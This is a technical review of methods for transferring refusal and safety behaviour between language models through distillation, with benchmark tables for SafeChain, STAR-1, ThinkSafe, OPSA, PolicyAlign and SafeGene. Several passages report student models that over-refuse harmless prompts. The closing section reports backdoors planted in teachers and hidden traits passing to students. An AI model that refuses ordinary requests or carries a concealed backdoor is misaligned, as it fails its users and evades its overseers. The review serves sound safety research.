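A developer can avoid mislabelled preference pairs by leaving out rejected answers and using only supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A stronger model, the teacher, answers a set of prompts, and the student trains to reproduce the answers. For each example, the loss is

loss = −log π(answer)

where π(answer) is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's whole answer. Training makes every token of that answer more probable, whether or not it has anything to do with safety. If the teacher writes 500 tokens of reasoning and then a 20-token refusal, 96% of the tokens the student copies are reasoning.

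The choice of teacher therefore matters especially for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Training a model to reason about mathematics and code can weaken its safety, and later safety training can weaken its reasoning. Several groups have published datasets meant to restore safety without weakening reasoning. These datasets contain a larger model's reasoning as well as its final answers.

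*THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these datasets, SafeChain and STAR-1, on the same students. SafeChain has 40,000 examples. Its prompts come from WildJailbreak, and its reasoning and answers come from DeepSeek's R1, a 685-billion-parameter model. STAR-1 has 1,000 examples. A larger model wrote reasoning that followed a safety policy, and a judge model picked the best examples.

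### Two datasets and nine students

Six of the students were Qwen3 models, and the other three were R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning smaller Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers. The table shows each student's safety score, where lower is better. The score is the average of four percentages: the rates of harmful answers on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, and the over-refusal rate on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that look harmful.

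| Student | Before | After SafeChain | After STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 50.2 | 45.8 | 47.7 |
| R1-Distill 7B | 43.7 | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| R1-Distill 8B | 39.1 | 33.7 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.2 | 45.3 | 41.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 35.3 | 37.6 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 22.6 | 31.6 | 20.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 19.6 | 29.4 | 15.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 17.4 | 33.1 | – |
| Qwen3 32B | 19.7 | 31.7 | – |

SafeChain made all three R1-Distill students safer and five of the six Qwen3 students less safe. This may be because the R1-Distill students had already learned to reason from R1, the model that wrote SafeChain's answers. But the larger Qwen3 students were also much safer to begin with, so their safety had more room to fall.

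The starting level seems to explain most of the difference, since the two 8B students were 19.5 points apart before training and only 4.3 points apart afterwards. SafeChain seems to move a student towards a safety level set by the data, so it makes an unsafe student safer and a safe one less safe.

The pattern is clearest on StrongREJECT. The four largest Qwen3 students gave harmful answers to between 3% and 8% of its prompts before training, and to between 39% and 47% afterwards. R1-Distill 8B ended in the same range, at 46%, but had started at 54%. On WildJailbreak, the source of SafeChain's prompts, Qwen3 8B improved slightly, from 38.4% to 36.4%.

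Students with similar starting scores allow a rough test of whether ancestry matters. Qwen3 0.6B and R1-Distill 1.5B both started near 50, and SafeChain improved them by 3.0 and 4.4 points. Qwen3 1.7B started at 35.3 and got worse by 2.3 points, while R1-Distill 8B started at 39.1 and improved by 5.4. Ancestry may have some effect, but these students also differ in size, and small gaps could be due to chance. Any effect would come mainly from tuning, because DeepSeek built the 1.5B and 7B students from Qwen 2.5 models that Alibaba pretrained.

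STAR-1 improved every student trained on it and brought the two 8B students to within two points of each other. But it also made both refuse more harmless prompts on XSTest, where over-refusal rose from 0.4% to 12.0% for R1-Distill 8B and to 6.8% from the same starting rate for Qwen3 8B.

It isn't clear why STAR-1 worked better than SafeChain. Lee and colleagues kept each dataset's original training settings, so training took about 15,000 updates on SafeChain and 625 on STAR-1. Example selection may also have contributed. SafeChain's developers sampled five answers to each prompt and kept the prompt only if a judge classed all five as safe. A prompt that R1 answers safely 90% of the time has a 59% chance of passing this filter, while one that it answers safely half the time has a 3% chance. The filter therefore removes most of the prompts that R1 often answers unsafely.

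Copying refusals without real reasoning caused a different problem: the model refused many harmless prompts. Lee and colleagues also tested DirectRefusal, which puts the same short piece of "thinking" in front of 1,000 existing refusals. It lowered Qwen3 8B's rate of harmful answers on HarmBench from 35.1% to 24.4%, but the model then refused 37.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest.

### Refusals in the student's own words

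Lee and colleagues' method, ThinkSafe, keeps SafeChain's prompts but has the student write the answers. The researchers add an instruction to each harmful prompt, saying that the prompt is harmful and that the model should refuse it. The student then reasons about the request and usually refuses. The researchers discard any answers that Llama-Guard-3 classes as unsafe. The student answers harmless prompts without the added instruction. The researchers then fine-tune the student on the original prompts paired with its own answers, so that it learns to refuse without the instruction.

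The argument for this method rests on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If r is the distribution of answers in the training data and p is the student's own distribution before training, then

KL(r ‖ p) = sum over all answers of r × log(r ÷ p)

The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical, and large if the training data often contains answers that the student would hardly ever give.

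Suppose that a student complies with a certain harmful prompt with probability 0.8, refuses briefly with probability 0.15 and refuses with reasons with probability 0.05. A filter removes the compliant answers, which leaves 75% brief refusals and 25% reasoned ones. The divergence of this mixture from the student's original behaviour is

0.75 × log(0.75 ÷ 0.15) + 0.25 × log(0.25 ÷ 0.05) = 1.61

Now suppose that a teacher gives brief refusals 10% of the time and reasoned ones 90% of the time. Its divergence from the student is

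0.1 × log(0.1 ÷ 0.15) + 0.9 × log(0.9 ÷ 0.05) = 2.56

No mixture of refusals can have a divergence below 1.61, because any of them requires the student to stop complying. Lee and colleagues prove the general rule:

divergence = −log(a) + extra

Here a is the probability that the student's own answer passes the filter (0.2 in the example). The extra term measures how much the training answers differ from the student's accepted answers. It is 0 for the student's own mixture and 0.95 for the teacher's.

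The added instruction complicates this, because it can change how the student refuses as well as how often. If the instruction made half of the refusals reasoned, the divergence would be 1.75, well below the teacher's. At 95%, it would be 2.74, higher than the teacher's. In theory, therefore, ThinkSafe is better only when the instruction distorts the student's answers less than a teacher would, averaged over harmful and harmless prompts. ThinkSafe has an advantage on harmless prompts because it adds no instruction to them.

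One measurement suggests the distortion is small in practice. Lee and colleagues calculated perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between at each token. Before training, Qwen3 1.7B had a perplexity of 1.55 on ThinkSafe's data and 7.35 on STAR-1's. The student could easily predict its own refusals, even though it had written them under an unusual instruction.

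A small divergence means that training changes the student little, which may help preserve its other abilities, but it doesn't mean that the answers are good. In the example, the teacher's reasoned refusals might teach the student more about which requests are harmful, and the theory doesn't account for this benefit. In one experiment, removing the reasoning from ThinkSafe's refusals left R1-Distill 7B with a safety score of 44.4 (lower is safer), no better than before training. With the reasoning, it scored 29.5. The smallest Qwen3 model was an exception and became slightly safer without the reasoning.

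### How much the student's own wording contributes

ThinkSafe gave the best safety score for six of the seven students in the main comparison, and usually did little harm to their reasoning ability. Qwen3 8B scored 4.5 with ThinkSafe and 29.4 with SafeChain (lower is safer). The exception was R1-Distill 8B, which scored 19.1 with ThinkSafe and 13.6 with STAR-1. However, it solved more reasoning problems with ThinkSafe, averaging 67.6% on four tests, compared with 64.5% with STAR-1.

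Llama-Guard both filtered ThinkSafe's training answers and judged the student's answers to the harmful test prompts, so the student might have learned to write answers that Llama-Guard in particular rates as safe. Qwen3 8B scored almost the same, 5.1, when WildGuard filtered the training answers instead, which makes this less likely.

ThinkSafe and SafeChain use the same prompts, but ThinkSafe replaces R1's answers with the student's own, tells the student to refuse, and uses a different filter. Lee and colleagues also tested a version without the instruction, in which the student answered the prompts normally and the researchers applied SafeChain's five-answer filter. This version scored 21.3, slightly worse than the untrained model. Replacing R1's answers with the student's own therefore accounts for about 8 of the 25 points between SafeChain and ThinkSafe on Qwen3 8B. The other 17 came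 with the instruction and the change of filter.

Lee and colleagues tested whether another model could write equally good refusals given the same instruction. They had two students of similar size, Qwen3 1.7B and R1-Distill 1.5B, write answers under that instruction, then trained each student on the other's answers.

R1-Distill's safety score improved by 14.3 points when it trained on Qwen3's answers, but by only 8.0 points when it trained on its own. With larger models, R1-Distill 7B gained 25.3 points from Qwen3 8B's answers and 14.3 from its own. A model's own answers are therefore not always the best training data for safety, and a safer model may write better refusals for a less safe one.

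However, the exchange reduced reasoning ability in every case. Qwen3 1.7B fell 22.6 points on the reasoning tests, from 64.9% to about 42%, after training on R1-Distill's answers. That is below R1-Distill's own score of 53.8%, so inheriting a weaker model's ability can't fully explain the drop. A clash between two styles of reasoning is a more likely cause, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

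Developers have to weigh these risks against the work a borrowed dataset saves, which in this case would be very little. Qwen3 0.6B took about 27 minutes to write its own training answers on two GPUs, and the training took 2.6 hours. The prompts were already available, so nobody had to write or collect new ones.

### Teachers and students that don't match

Similar experiments with more teachers show that a teacher's effect depends heavily on the student. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) combined seven teachers with six students. They gave each teacher a written safety policy with every prompt, so that it could reason about which rules applied. They then removed the policy, filtered out unsafe answers with Llama-Guard-3 and trained the students on the remaining reasoning and answers. The prompts came from STAR-41K, a larger collection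 by the developers of STAR-1.

Before this training, the students were ordinary chat models that didn't write out their reasoning. The table gives their attack success rates (ASR) on WildJailbreak with four of the teachers, all R1-Distill models.

| Student | Before | Qwen 1.5B teacher | Llama 8B teacher | Qwen 14B teacher | Qwen 32B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 18.7% | 20.0% | 11.0% | 44.1% | 25.6% |
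| Gemma 3 1B | – | 18.2% | 41.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 48.1% | 14.4% | 11.6% | 14.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 51.1% | 26.4% | 26.5% | 20.8% | 24.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.8% | 20.0% | 25.0% | 25.1% | 35.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 35.4% | 22.2% | 9.8% | 15.4% | 21.0% |

Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training prompts, but they didn't reliably produce safer students. The 32B teacher wasn't the best of the four for any student, and it left Qwen 2.5 7B less safe than before. One likely reason is that Llama-Guard filters out a weak teacher's unsafe answers, so the teacher's own failure rate matters much less.

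Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B are close in size, but different teachers worked better for them. With the Llama 8B teacher, the attack success rate (ASR) was 11.0% for the Llama student and 41.0% for the Gemma student. With the Qwen 14B teacher, the rates were 44.1% and 20.8%. In a swap test, this would count as a large model-specific effect. However, these two rows stand out in a table of many combinations, and each figure appears to come from a single training run, so a repeat would probably show a smaller effect.

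Model family wasn't a dependable guide to the best teacher in this comparison. The only one of the four teachers built from a Llama model was the best for the Llama student, but it was also the best for Qwen 2.5 0.5B and 14B.

Choosing the safest teacher could also make the student less capable. Qwen 2.5 7B had its lowest ASR, 20.0%, with the 1.5B teacher, but then solved only 24.0% of a set of school mathematics problems. With the 32B teacher, its ASR was 35.5% and it solved 76.7%. Small teachers may make students safer partly by making them less able to give useful answers of any kind, harmful or not.

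### What remains of the untuned student

A student model that has copied a teacher's reasoning can still give unsafe answers, often inconsistently. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt. For a good share of the prompts where the first answer was unsafe, more than half of the eight answers were safe.

The researchers then compared the tuned student with the same student before training. They ran both versions on each prompt and answer and measured how similar their internal representations were at the last token. The representations were more similar for unsafe answers than for safe ones. When the researchers picked whichever of the eight answers had the least similar representations, the ASR on WildJailbreak fell by an average of 31.3% relative to taking the first answer. Picking an answer at random made almost no difference.

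Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the unsafe behaviour comes from the "base model". They usually use this term for the student before their own fine-tuning, which was an instruct model that had already received general and safety tuning from its developer. The unsafe answers could therefore come from its pretraining, that earlier tuning or both.

A simpler explanation may be that training mainly taught the student a new way of refusing. Its refusals would then differ most from its old behaviour, and answers without the new way of refusing would resemble the old model's, no matter where the old model had learned them.

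The researchers ran a similar experiment with true base models, but on instruct models that hadn't copied a teacher's reasoning. Picking the answer least like the pretrained model's hardly helped. The ASR fell by 2.3% on one test and 0.8% on another, and rose by 0.5% on the third. These results don't support the idea that pretraining causes the failures, but they don't rule it out for students that have copied a teacher, because nobody compared those students with their own base models.

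### Safe answers that made students less safe

Copying a teacher's answers can make a student less safe, even when nearly all of those answers are safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, answered about 28,000 harmful or sensitive prompts in ten languages. Three chat models trained on its final answers without its reasoning. The researchers tested these students on 3,150 other harmful prompts, also in ten languages. The table gives the share of prompts that drew an unsafe answer.

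| Student | Before | All of o1-mini's answers | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

The teacher gave unsafe answers to only 3.1% of the test prompts, yet all three students gave unsafe answers more often after training. When the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds, Llama's increase was not statistically significant. Gemma's increase was large every time, and its final rate of unsafe answers averaged 19.7%, while Qwen's increase was small but consistent.

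Qwen's increase is also small enough for errors by the judge, GPT-4o, to matter. In a check on 300 answers from the tuned students, GPT-4o classed 150 as unsafe, while human raters classed 136 as unsafe. If GPT-4o was less strict with the untuned models, some of Qwen's increase could be a judging error, but such an error can't explain a change as large as Gemma's.

Zhang and colleagues suspected that the problem came from answers that were safe but close to harmful, such as careful discussions of a controversial subject. A strong teacher model can write these without revealing anything dangerous, but a student may copy its helpful tone and willingness to engage without learning where the teacher would have stopped.

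A judge model classed 33.1% of o1-mini's answers as such "boundary" cases and 57.2% as simple refusals. Training on the simple refusals alone made Llama and Qwen safer than before. Gemma still became less safe, but by 7 points instead of 17.

This supports the explanation but doesn't settle it. The reduced dataset was at least a third smaller, so the students also trained for less time, and the researchers don't describe a comparison that removed the same number of answers at random. The test contained only harmful prompts, so it couldn't detect over-refusal.

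Whatever the cause, the same set of answers had very different effects on the three student models. Model size doesn't fully explain the difference. In a test with larger models, the rate of unsafe answers rose by 6.8 points for Gemma 3 12B but by only 0.9 points for Qwen3 14B.

All three students also lost 4.6 to 7.8 points in mathematical ability, and removing the boundary answers didn't reverse the loss. In Swahili and Javanese, which the training data didn't include, Qwen gave fewer garbled answers after training but more unsafe ones, because it had seemed safe before partly by failing to write coherent replies.

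### The limits of self-written refusals

Having the student write its own answers avoids some of these problems, but only if the student can already recognize the harm. Lee and colleagues expect their method to fail on a base model without safety training, because an instruction to refuse may not produce a sensible refusal. The method can also fail on a tuned model when the developer wants the model to refuse something its original safety training didn't cover.

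In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. Before this training, the model refused only 9.5% of the manipulative requests. Even with an instruction to refuse, as in ThinkSafe, 19.9% of about 40,000 prompts didn't produce an acceptable refusal. In ThinkSafe, Lee and colleagues' filter removed just 0.16% of the harmful prompts for the same model, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because that filter required only a safe answer, not a refusal.

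López-Ávila and colleagues tried the failed prompts again, up to four times in all, with a more forceful instruction in the later attempts. This left only 79 prompts without a refusal. Discarding the failed prompts instead would have removed many of the prompts the model most needed to learn from. SafeChain's five-answer filter has the same weakness to a greater degree, whichever model writes the answers.

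Training on these refusals alone made the model far too cautious. It refused 84.8% of manipulative political requests, and its average rate of unsafe answers on three general safety tests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. But its over-refusal rate on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%, even though the training prompts were all political and most of the test prompts weren't. A student that writes its own refusals can evidently learn to refuse many harmless requests if the data contains no harmless prompts. ThinkSafe included harmless prompts, which probably explains why the over-refusal rate of its Qwen3 8B model rose only from 0.4% to 1.2%.

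Over-refusal also depended on who had answered the harmless prompts. López-Ávila and colleagues added about 5,000 harmless examples from SafeChain to their refusals, first with SafeChain's original answers and then with the student's own. Over-refusal on XSTest was 15.2% with the original answers and 5.2% with the student's. With a second set of refusals, the rates were 25.2% and 4.4%. Changing the random seed could move this measure by as much as 8 points, so the second comparison is the stronger evidence. The researchers checked that the student's answers weren't refusals but didn't check SafeChain's, so the check may account for part of the improvement. Training on the student's answers also led to slightly more unsafe behaviour on the general tests.

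To teach models a finer distinction between harmless and manipulative requests, the researchers wrote pairs of prompts on the same subject. One prompt might ask what role an agency played in carrying out a refugee policy, and the other might ask for an argument that the agency acted maliciously. They tested the trained models on 1,539 new pairs. Adding answers to the harmless training prompts lowered over-refusal on the harmless test prompts from 32.9% to 4.2%. Refusals of the manipulative test prompts also fell, from 91.9% to 87.7%.

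This experiment was separate from the one that produced the 74% rate, so it doesn't show that paired prompts would have fixed that model. The benefit also carried over to a second student. In a later comparison, harmless paired examples lowered over-refusal on the test pairs by 48 points for Qwen3 8B and 53 points for R1-Distill 7B, while refusals of the manipulative prompts fell by only 3 and 4 points.

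## Passing safety between models without a fixed set of answers

A model trained on another model's answers can become less capable because their style of reasoning is unfamiliar to it. In 2026, several groups published methods that instead reuse a teacher model's feedback on each word, a written safety policy, or a set of weight changes. In most of these methods, the target model writes its own answers throughout training, so the answers change as the model does.

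### How on-policy distillation works

Distillation means training a student to match a teacher. In on-policy distillation, the text comes from the student:

1. The student receives a prompt and writes an answer.
2. The teacher reads the prompt and the student's answer. At every token, it gives a probability to each possible next token, but it writes nothing itself.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities at each of those points towards the teacher's.
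4. The updated student writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

A common loss adds up the KL divergence between the two models over the tokens of the student's answer:

loss = sum over tokens of KL(student ‖ teacher)

Suppose the student has begun its answer to a harmful request with "Sure." and only three next words are possible. The student gives "First" a probability of 0.7, "But" 0.2 and "I" 0.1. The teacher gives them 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The divergence at this point is

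0.7 × log(0.7 ÷ 0.1) + 0.2 × log(0.2 ÷ 0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1 ÷ 0.3) = 1.03

The penalty comes from "First", to which the student gives a high probability and the teacher doesn't. Training makes "First" less likely and "But" more likely, so the student learns to change course when a response has started badly.

A safe teacher opens with a refusal, so a student trained on the teacher's own text would learn how to continue after "I can't help with that" but would rarely learn how to recover after starting with "Sure."

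### A teacher with safe pretraining and little ability

SafeLM, the model pretrained on a corpus rewritten for safety, retains its refusal behavior well during later training but has very little knowledge. Shang and colleagues tried to transfer its safety without also transferring this lack of knowledge.

The teacher was the base version of SafeLM-1.7B. The students were SmolLM2-1.7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3 8B, all with ordinary pretraining. The students answered prompts from SafeLM's safety-pretraining text, and SafeLM scored up to 256 tokens of each answer. Because this version of SafeLM had never learned to follow instructions, the researchers combined distillation with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on chat and public safety data, giving distillation a weight of 70% in the loss.

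They then trained every model on school mathematics and measured how much its average attack success rate (ASR) rose on four tests. The table gives the results for the 1.7B models, with general ability averaged over four other tests.

| Model and safety training | ASR before mathematics | ASR after | Rise in points | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, ordinary safety tuning | 0.16% | 0.80% | 0.64 | 27.42% |
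| SmolLM2, ordinary safety tuning | 2.58% | 14.16% | 11.58 | 48.00% |
| SmolLM2, on-policy with SafeLM | 0.16% | 5.16% | 5.00 | 48.20% |
| SmolLM2, trained on SafeLM's own text | 0.31% | 15.47% | 15.16 | 46.51% |
| SmolLM2, on-policy with a teacher made safe only after pretraining | 1.78% | 15.82% | 14.04 | 48.12% |

The last two rows are controls, each with one part of the method removed. Both did slightly worse than ordinary safety tuning, so the lasting safety seems to need both a safety-pretrained teacher and on-policy training. Before the mathematics, the student trained on SafeLM's text looked almost as safe as the one trained on-policy, so an ordinary safety test would have missed the difference.

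The control that used SafeLM's text also reversed the direction of the KL divergence, so it changed more than who wrote the answers. On-policy training made specific harmful words in SmolLM2's answers much less likely than training on SafeLM's text did. However, the on-policy student and SafeLM both strongly suppressed the five words shown, so these examples favour the on-policy method.

None of the four general tests measures over-refusal. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, safety text late in pretraining also made refusals last longer, but that model refused more harmless requests too. These students could also be refusing more harmless requests.

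### Matching different tokenizers

The Llama students split text into tokens differently from SafeLM. For example, "ammonium" is one token in SafeLM, but Llama 3.2 splits it into "ammon" and "ium". If training matches tokens by position, it compares different pieces of text at every position after that word.

Shang and colleagues used a method called GOLD, which first groups the tokens that cover the same stretch of text. It multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in each group to get one probability for the group. It compares the two models directly on tokens that exist in both vocabularies. For the rest, it sorts each model's probabilities from high to low and compares the sorted lists.

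An older method, ULD, pairs tokens by position and compares only their sorted lists of probabilities. A teacher that gives "Sorry" a 90% probability and a student that gives "Sure" a 90% probability could therefore appear to match perfectly. After the mathematics training, the 3B student had an ASR of 23.58% with ULD, worse than the 18.74% with ordinary safety tuning.

With GOLD, the 3B student's ASR rose by 9.87 points, compared with 18.19 after ordinary safety tuning. For the 8B student, the rises were 11.42 and 16.19 points. Distillation therefore prevented 57% of the rise in SmolLM2, 46% in the 3B Llama and 29% in the 8B Llama. The benefit was smaller for students that were larger and less like the teacher, but three students are too few to tell which of these differences mattered.

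The protection was limited when the researchers replaced part of the mathematics data with unsafe answers from BeaverTails. With 10% unsafe data, the distilled SmolLM2 had an ASR of 51.0% on BeaverTails questions, compared with 57.4% after ordinary safety tuning. At 20% and above, the two ASRs were about equal. SafeLM itself stayed much safer, with an ASR of 23.2% at 20% unsafe data and 40.8% at 40%.

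A similar experiment used distillation to pass on a lack of knowledge from a Deep Ignorance model, whose developers had filtered dangerous biology out of its corpus, to Zephyr-7B. The student's accuracy on questions about dangerous biology was 31.3% after distillation and 32.0% after mathematics training. A standard method for removing knowledge from a finished model lowered accuracy to 28.1%, but it then rose to 36.3%. However, distillation reduced general ability more, to an average of 51.4% compared with 56.9% for the standard method.

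### A model as its own teacher

Few safety-pretrained models exist, but a model can also teach itself. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called OPSA, in which the teacher is a frozen copy of the student. The teacher's prompt includes an extra instruction that the student is not given. For harmful requests the instruction is to refuse, and for harmless ones it is to help.

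It resembles ThinkSafe, in which a model writes refusals under an instruction and then trains on them. But ThinkSafe collects the answers only once, as a fixed dataset. Fu and colleagues compared the two methods on five Qwen3 and R1-Distill models, using SafeChain's prompts throughout. The safety score in the table is 100 minus the average of five rates, three for harmful answers and two for over-refusal, so higher is better.

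| Training answers | Safety score | Reasoning and coding |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting models) | 67.2 | 68.3% |
| SafeChain's original answers | 74.5 | 63.8% |
| The model's own, collected once (ThinkSafe) | 85.7 | 64.8% |
| The model's own, renewed during training (OPSA) | 89.7 | 67.9% |

About half of the total safety gain came with the switch from SafeChain's answers to ThinkSafe's. Renewing the answers added another 4 points of safety and recovered most of the lost reasoning, but for the 8B Qwen model the safety gain was only 0.3 points.

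Fu and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to where refusal happens in an answer. They compared the teacher's and the student's probabilities on 500 harmful prompts and found that the two differed most in the first ten tokens, at words such as "Sure" and "Here". ThinkSafe gives every token of an answer equal weight, and its student still differed from the teacher there. OPSA's student differed much less, but this only weakly confirms their explanation because OPSA trains the student to reduce this difference.

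The 4 points may not all come from on-policy training, because OPSA differs from ThinkSafe in other ways. It learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible token rather than from one written answer, and it tells the teacher not to refuse harmless requests, which ThinkSafe doesn't do.

*EOPSA* (Liu, Sun et al., 2026) reran OPSA and ThinkSafe on three models. OPSA was again safer, blocking an average of 92.9% of harmful prompts against ThinkSafe's 81.0%. But both averaged 66.4% on reasoning, and OPSA refused 9.9% of harmless prompts, against 3.2% for ThinkSafe. OPSA's safety gain therefore looks reliable, but its reasoning gain may depend on the training setup.

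Against attacks that adapt to the model, OPSA had a lower attack success rate than ThinkSafe in 13 of the 20 combinations of model and attack that Fu and colleagues tested. It did best when the attack supplied the opening words of the answer, but did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models when another language model kept rewriting the prompt.

### When self-teaching works

OPSA needs a model that can already refuse when told to. To choose an instruction, Fu and colleagues measured how often each one turned an unsafe answer into a safe one before any training. On Qwen3 0.6B, a weak instruction did so for 11% of harmful requests and a strict one for 77.5%. After training with the weak instruction, the model gave harmful answers to 73.0% of HarmBench requests, compared with 5.1% after training with the strict one.

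The strict instruction also worked best of the three on the two other models tested, so developers can probably reuse it. But its effect varied, and on R1-Distill 1.5B it turned only 54.3% of requests into safe answers.

Liu and colleagues had the student model write the start of an unsafe answer and the teacher model finish it. The longer the student's part was, the less often even a good teacher got back to a safe answer, so the teacher's scores late in the text are unreliable guidance.

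Many of its corrections also have nothing to do with safety. About 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the total difference between teacher and student, and 71% of those tokens were punctuation, common words or other neutral choices. Liu and colleagues therefore kept early training answers short and trained only on tokens that signal a turn towards caution. Their method used fewer than eight tokens per answer, took 97% less training time than OPSA, and gave better average safety on all three models.

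The list of cautious words had to be different for each model family, because expressions of doubt vary between families. A language model compiled each list automatically, so the rules for making a list carried over from one family to another.

### Sharing a written policy

*PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the instruction to refuse with a full safety policy. It adapts its general policy from guidance on generative AI by the US standards agency NIST. A frontier model such as GPT-5.4, given the policy, generates requests that would violate it. The teacher is a copy of the student with the policy in its prompt. The student, whose prompt omits the policy, is trained on its own responses to match the teacher's behavior.

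The method chooses training prompts for each target model. The target writes one answer with the policy and one without, and each prompt gets a score:

score = average log-probability of the answer without the policy − average log-probability of the answer with it

Both averages are per token and use the probabilities the target assigns when it can't see the policy. If it typically gives each token a probability of 0.5 in its usual answer and 0.1 in the policy-guided one, the score is log(0.5 ÷ 0.1), or about 1.61. A high score means the policy changes the target's behaviour a lot, and training uses the prompts with the highest scores.

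Qwen 2.5 7B resisted 87.6% of WildJailbreak prompts after training on this selection, compared with 74.1% after training on randomly chosen prompts. Choosing prompts for a particular model can therefore help considerably. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain is specific to Qwen, because the researchers didn't train another model on the same selection.

The next table averages the results for four Llama and Qwen models. The ASR covers four tests, and the harmless prompts come from XSTest.

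| Method | ASR | Harmless prompts answered | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting models) | 26.0% | 94.4% | 45.8% |
| Policy in every prompt, no training | 11.6% | 76.9% | 45.9% |
| SFT on answers that another model wrote from the policy | 6.1% | 75.5% | 41.9% |
| PolicyAlign | 5.1% | 89.2% | 46.3% |

PolicyAlign made models only one point safer than SFT on another model's answers did. Its main advantage was that the models answered far more harmless prompts and kept their general ability. This fits other experiments, where training on another model's answers often improves safety but damages something else.

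The method also worked for medicine, law and finance, with policies based on professional codes of conduct. However, *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) traces a collapse in training to the teacher that had the written principles in its prompt, and adds a round of SFT beforehand to correct it.

### Sharing weights

In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) tried to store safety as a reusable set of weight changes. They damaged a copy of a safe model by training it on 320 harmful examples. They then trained a small add-on to make the copy behave like the original again, and kept the parts of the add-on in layers that reacted more strongly to harmful text than to harmless text.

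A developer can attach this add-on to later versions of the model that have lost some safety through training on other tasks. For each layer,

weight change in the new version = α × stored weight change

The stored changes are fixed, and the developer adjusts only α, one number per layer, using 64 harmful and 64 harmless examples. Leaving every α at 1 raised the ASR on one test by only 1.0 to 1.6 points, so the stored changes account for most of the effect.

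Across five models and four tasks, task training raised the average attack success rate (ASR) from 32.2% to 39.9%, and SafeGene lowered it to 28.4% without reducing task accuracy. The reduction ranged from 4.4 points for Llama 3 8B to 21.5 points for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The absolute rates depend heavily on the judge. With another judge, 80 of 2,400 attacks on Qwen 2.5 7B counted as successful after task training, and 11 after SafeGene. The researchers didn't measure over-refusal.

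SafeGene needed a separate add-on for each of the five models, so it reuses safety only between versions of the same model. The researchers say that transfer requires a compatible architecture, but even that may not be enough. In Chang and colleagues' models, the refusal direction from one pretraining run worked in another run of the same architecture only after a rotation, so weight changes built on one run would probably fail on another.

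### What each method requires

| Method | What developers reuse | What the target needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation from SafeLM | The teacher's probabilities and its prompts | Token matching if its tokenizer differs | A safety-pretrained teacher, which scores new answers throughout training |
| OPSA | Labelled prompts and two instructions | The ability to refuse when told to | Two A100 GPUs for models up to 1.7B, four for 8B |
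| PolicyAlign | A policy and a pool of prompts | The ability to follow the policy when it is in the prompt | About 10 GPU hours for a 7B model and 16 for a 14B model |
| SafeGene | Weight changes | The same underlying model | 3,000 safety examples per model, then 128 per version |

A written policy is the most portable of these, and weights are the least. But a policy works only if the target model can interpret it. A model that doesn't recognize "Yahoo-Yahoo" as fraud won't refuse to help with it just because a policy forbids fraud. A separate teacher could supply that knowledge, but it could also pass on its own faults.

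### Whether a teacher's blind spots travel

Some of a teacher's faults do reach the student. When Shang and colleagues left out the ordinary chat and safety data, the 3B Llama's general ability fell from 51.1% to 47.4%, so training on SafeLM's scores alone did some damage. *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (Luo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that a weakness deliberately hidden in a teacher can pass to a student through on-policy distillation while the student's ordinary safety scores improve. The paper tested only Qwen 2.5 models, and a planted weakness may spread differently from one that arose by accident.

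A teacher's probabilities may carry more of these hidden traits than its text. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), a planted habit of refusing certain inputs passed weakly through the teacher's text and much more strongly through its probabilities. Using a different kind of student doesn't reliably prevent the transfer. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that a teacher's hidden preferences can reach students with a different corpus, size or architecture.

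This problem also affects text, though. *Imprinting* (2026) found that students trained on answers from a teacher willing to accept harm were less inclined to avoid harm than students of an ordinary teacher, even when the researchers had rewritten the answers.

The best evidence on natural weaknesses comes from Angell and colleagues, who used distillation to make three pairs of models more alike. Jailbreak prompts then transferred more often between the paired models. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), an earlier version of their study, describes the distillation. The result suggests that a student can acquire its teacher's weak points, but the experiment wasn't about distilling safety.

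In self-distillation, a model can't pick up blind spots from a different model, but it tends to keep its own because the teacher is a copy of the student. Wu and colleagues warn that a shared policy, by contrast, may pass its gaps or biases on to the models trained on it, and if many developers used the same policy, their models could all have the same gap.

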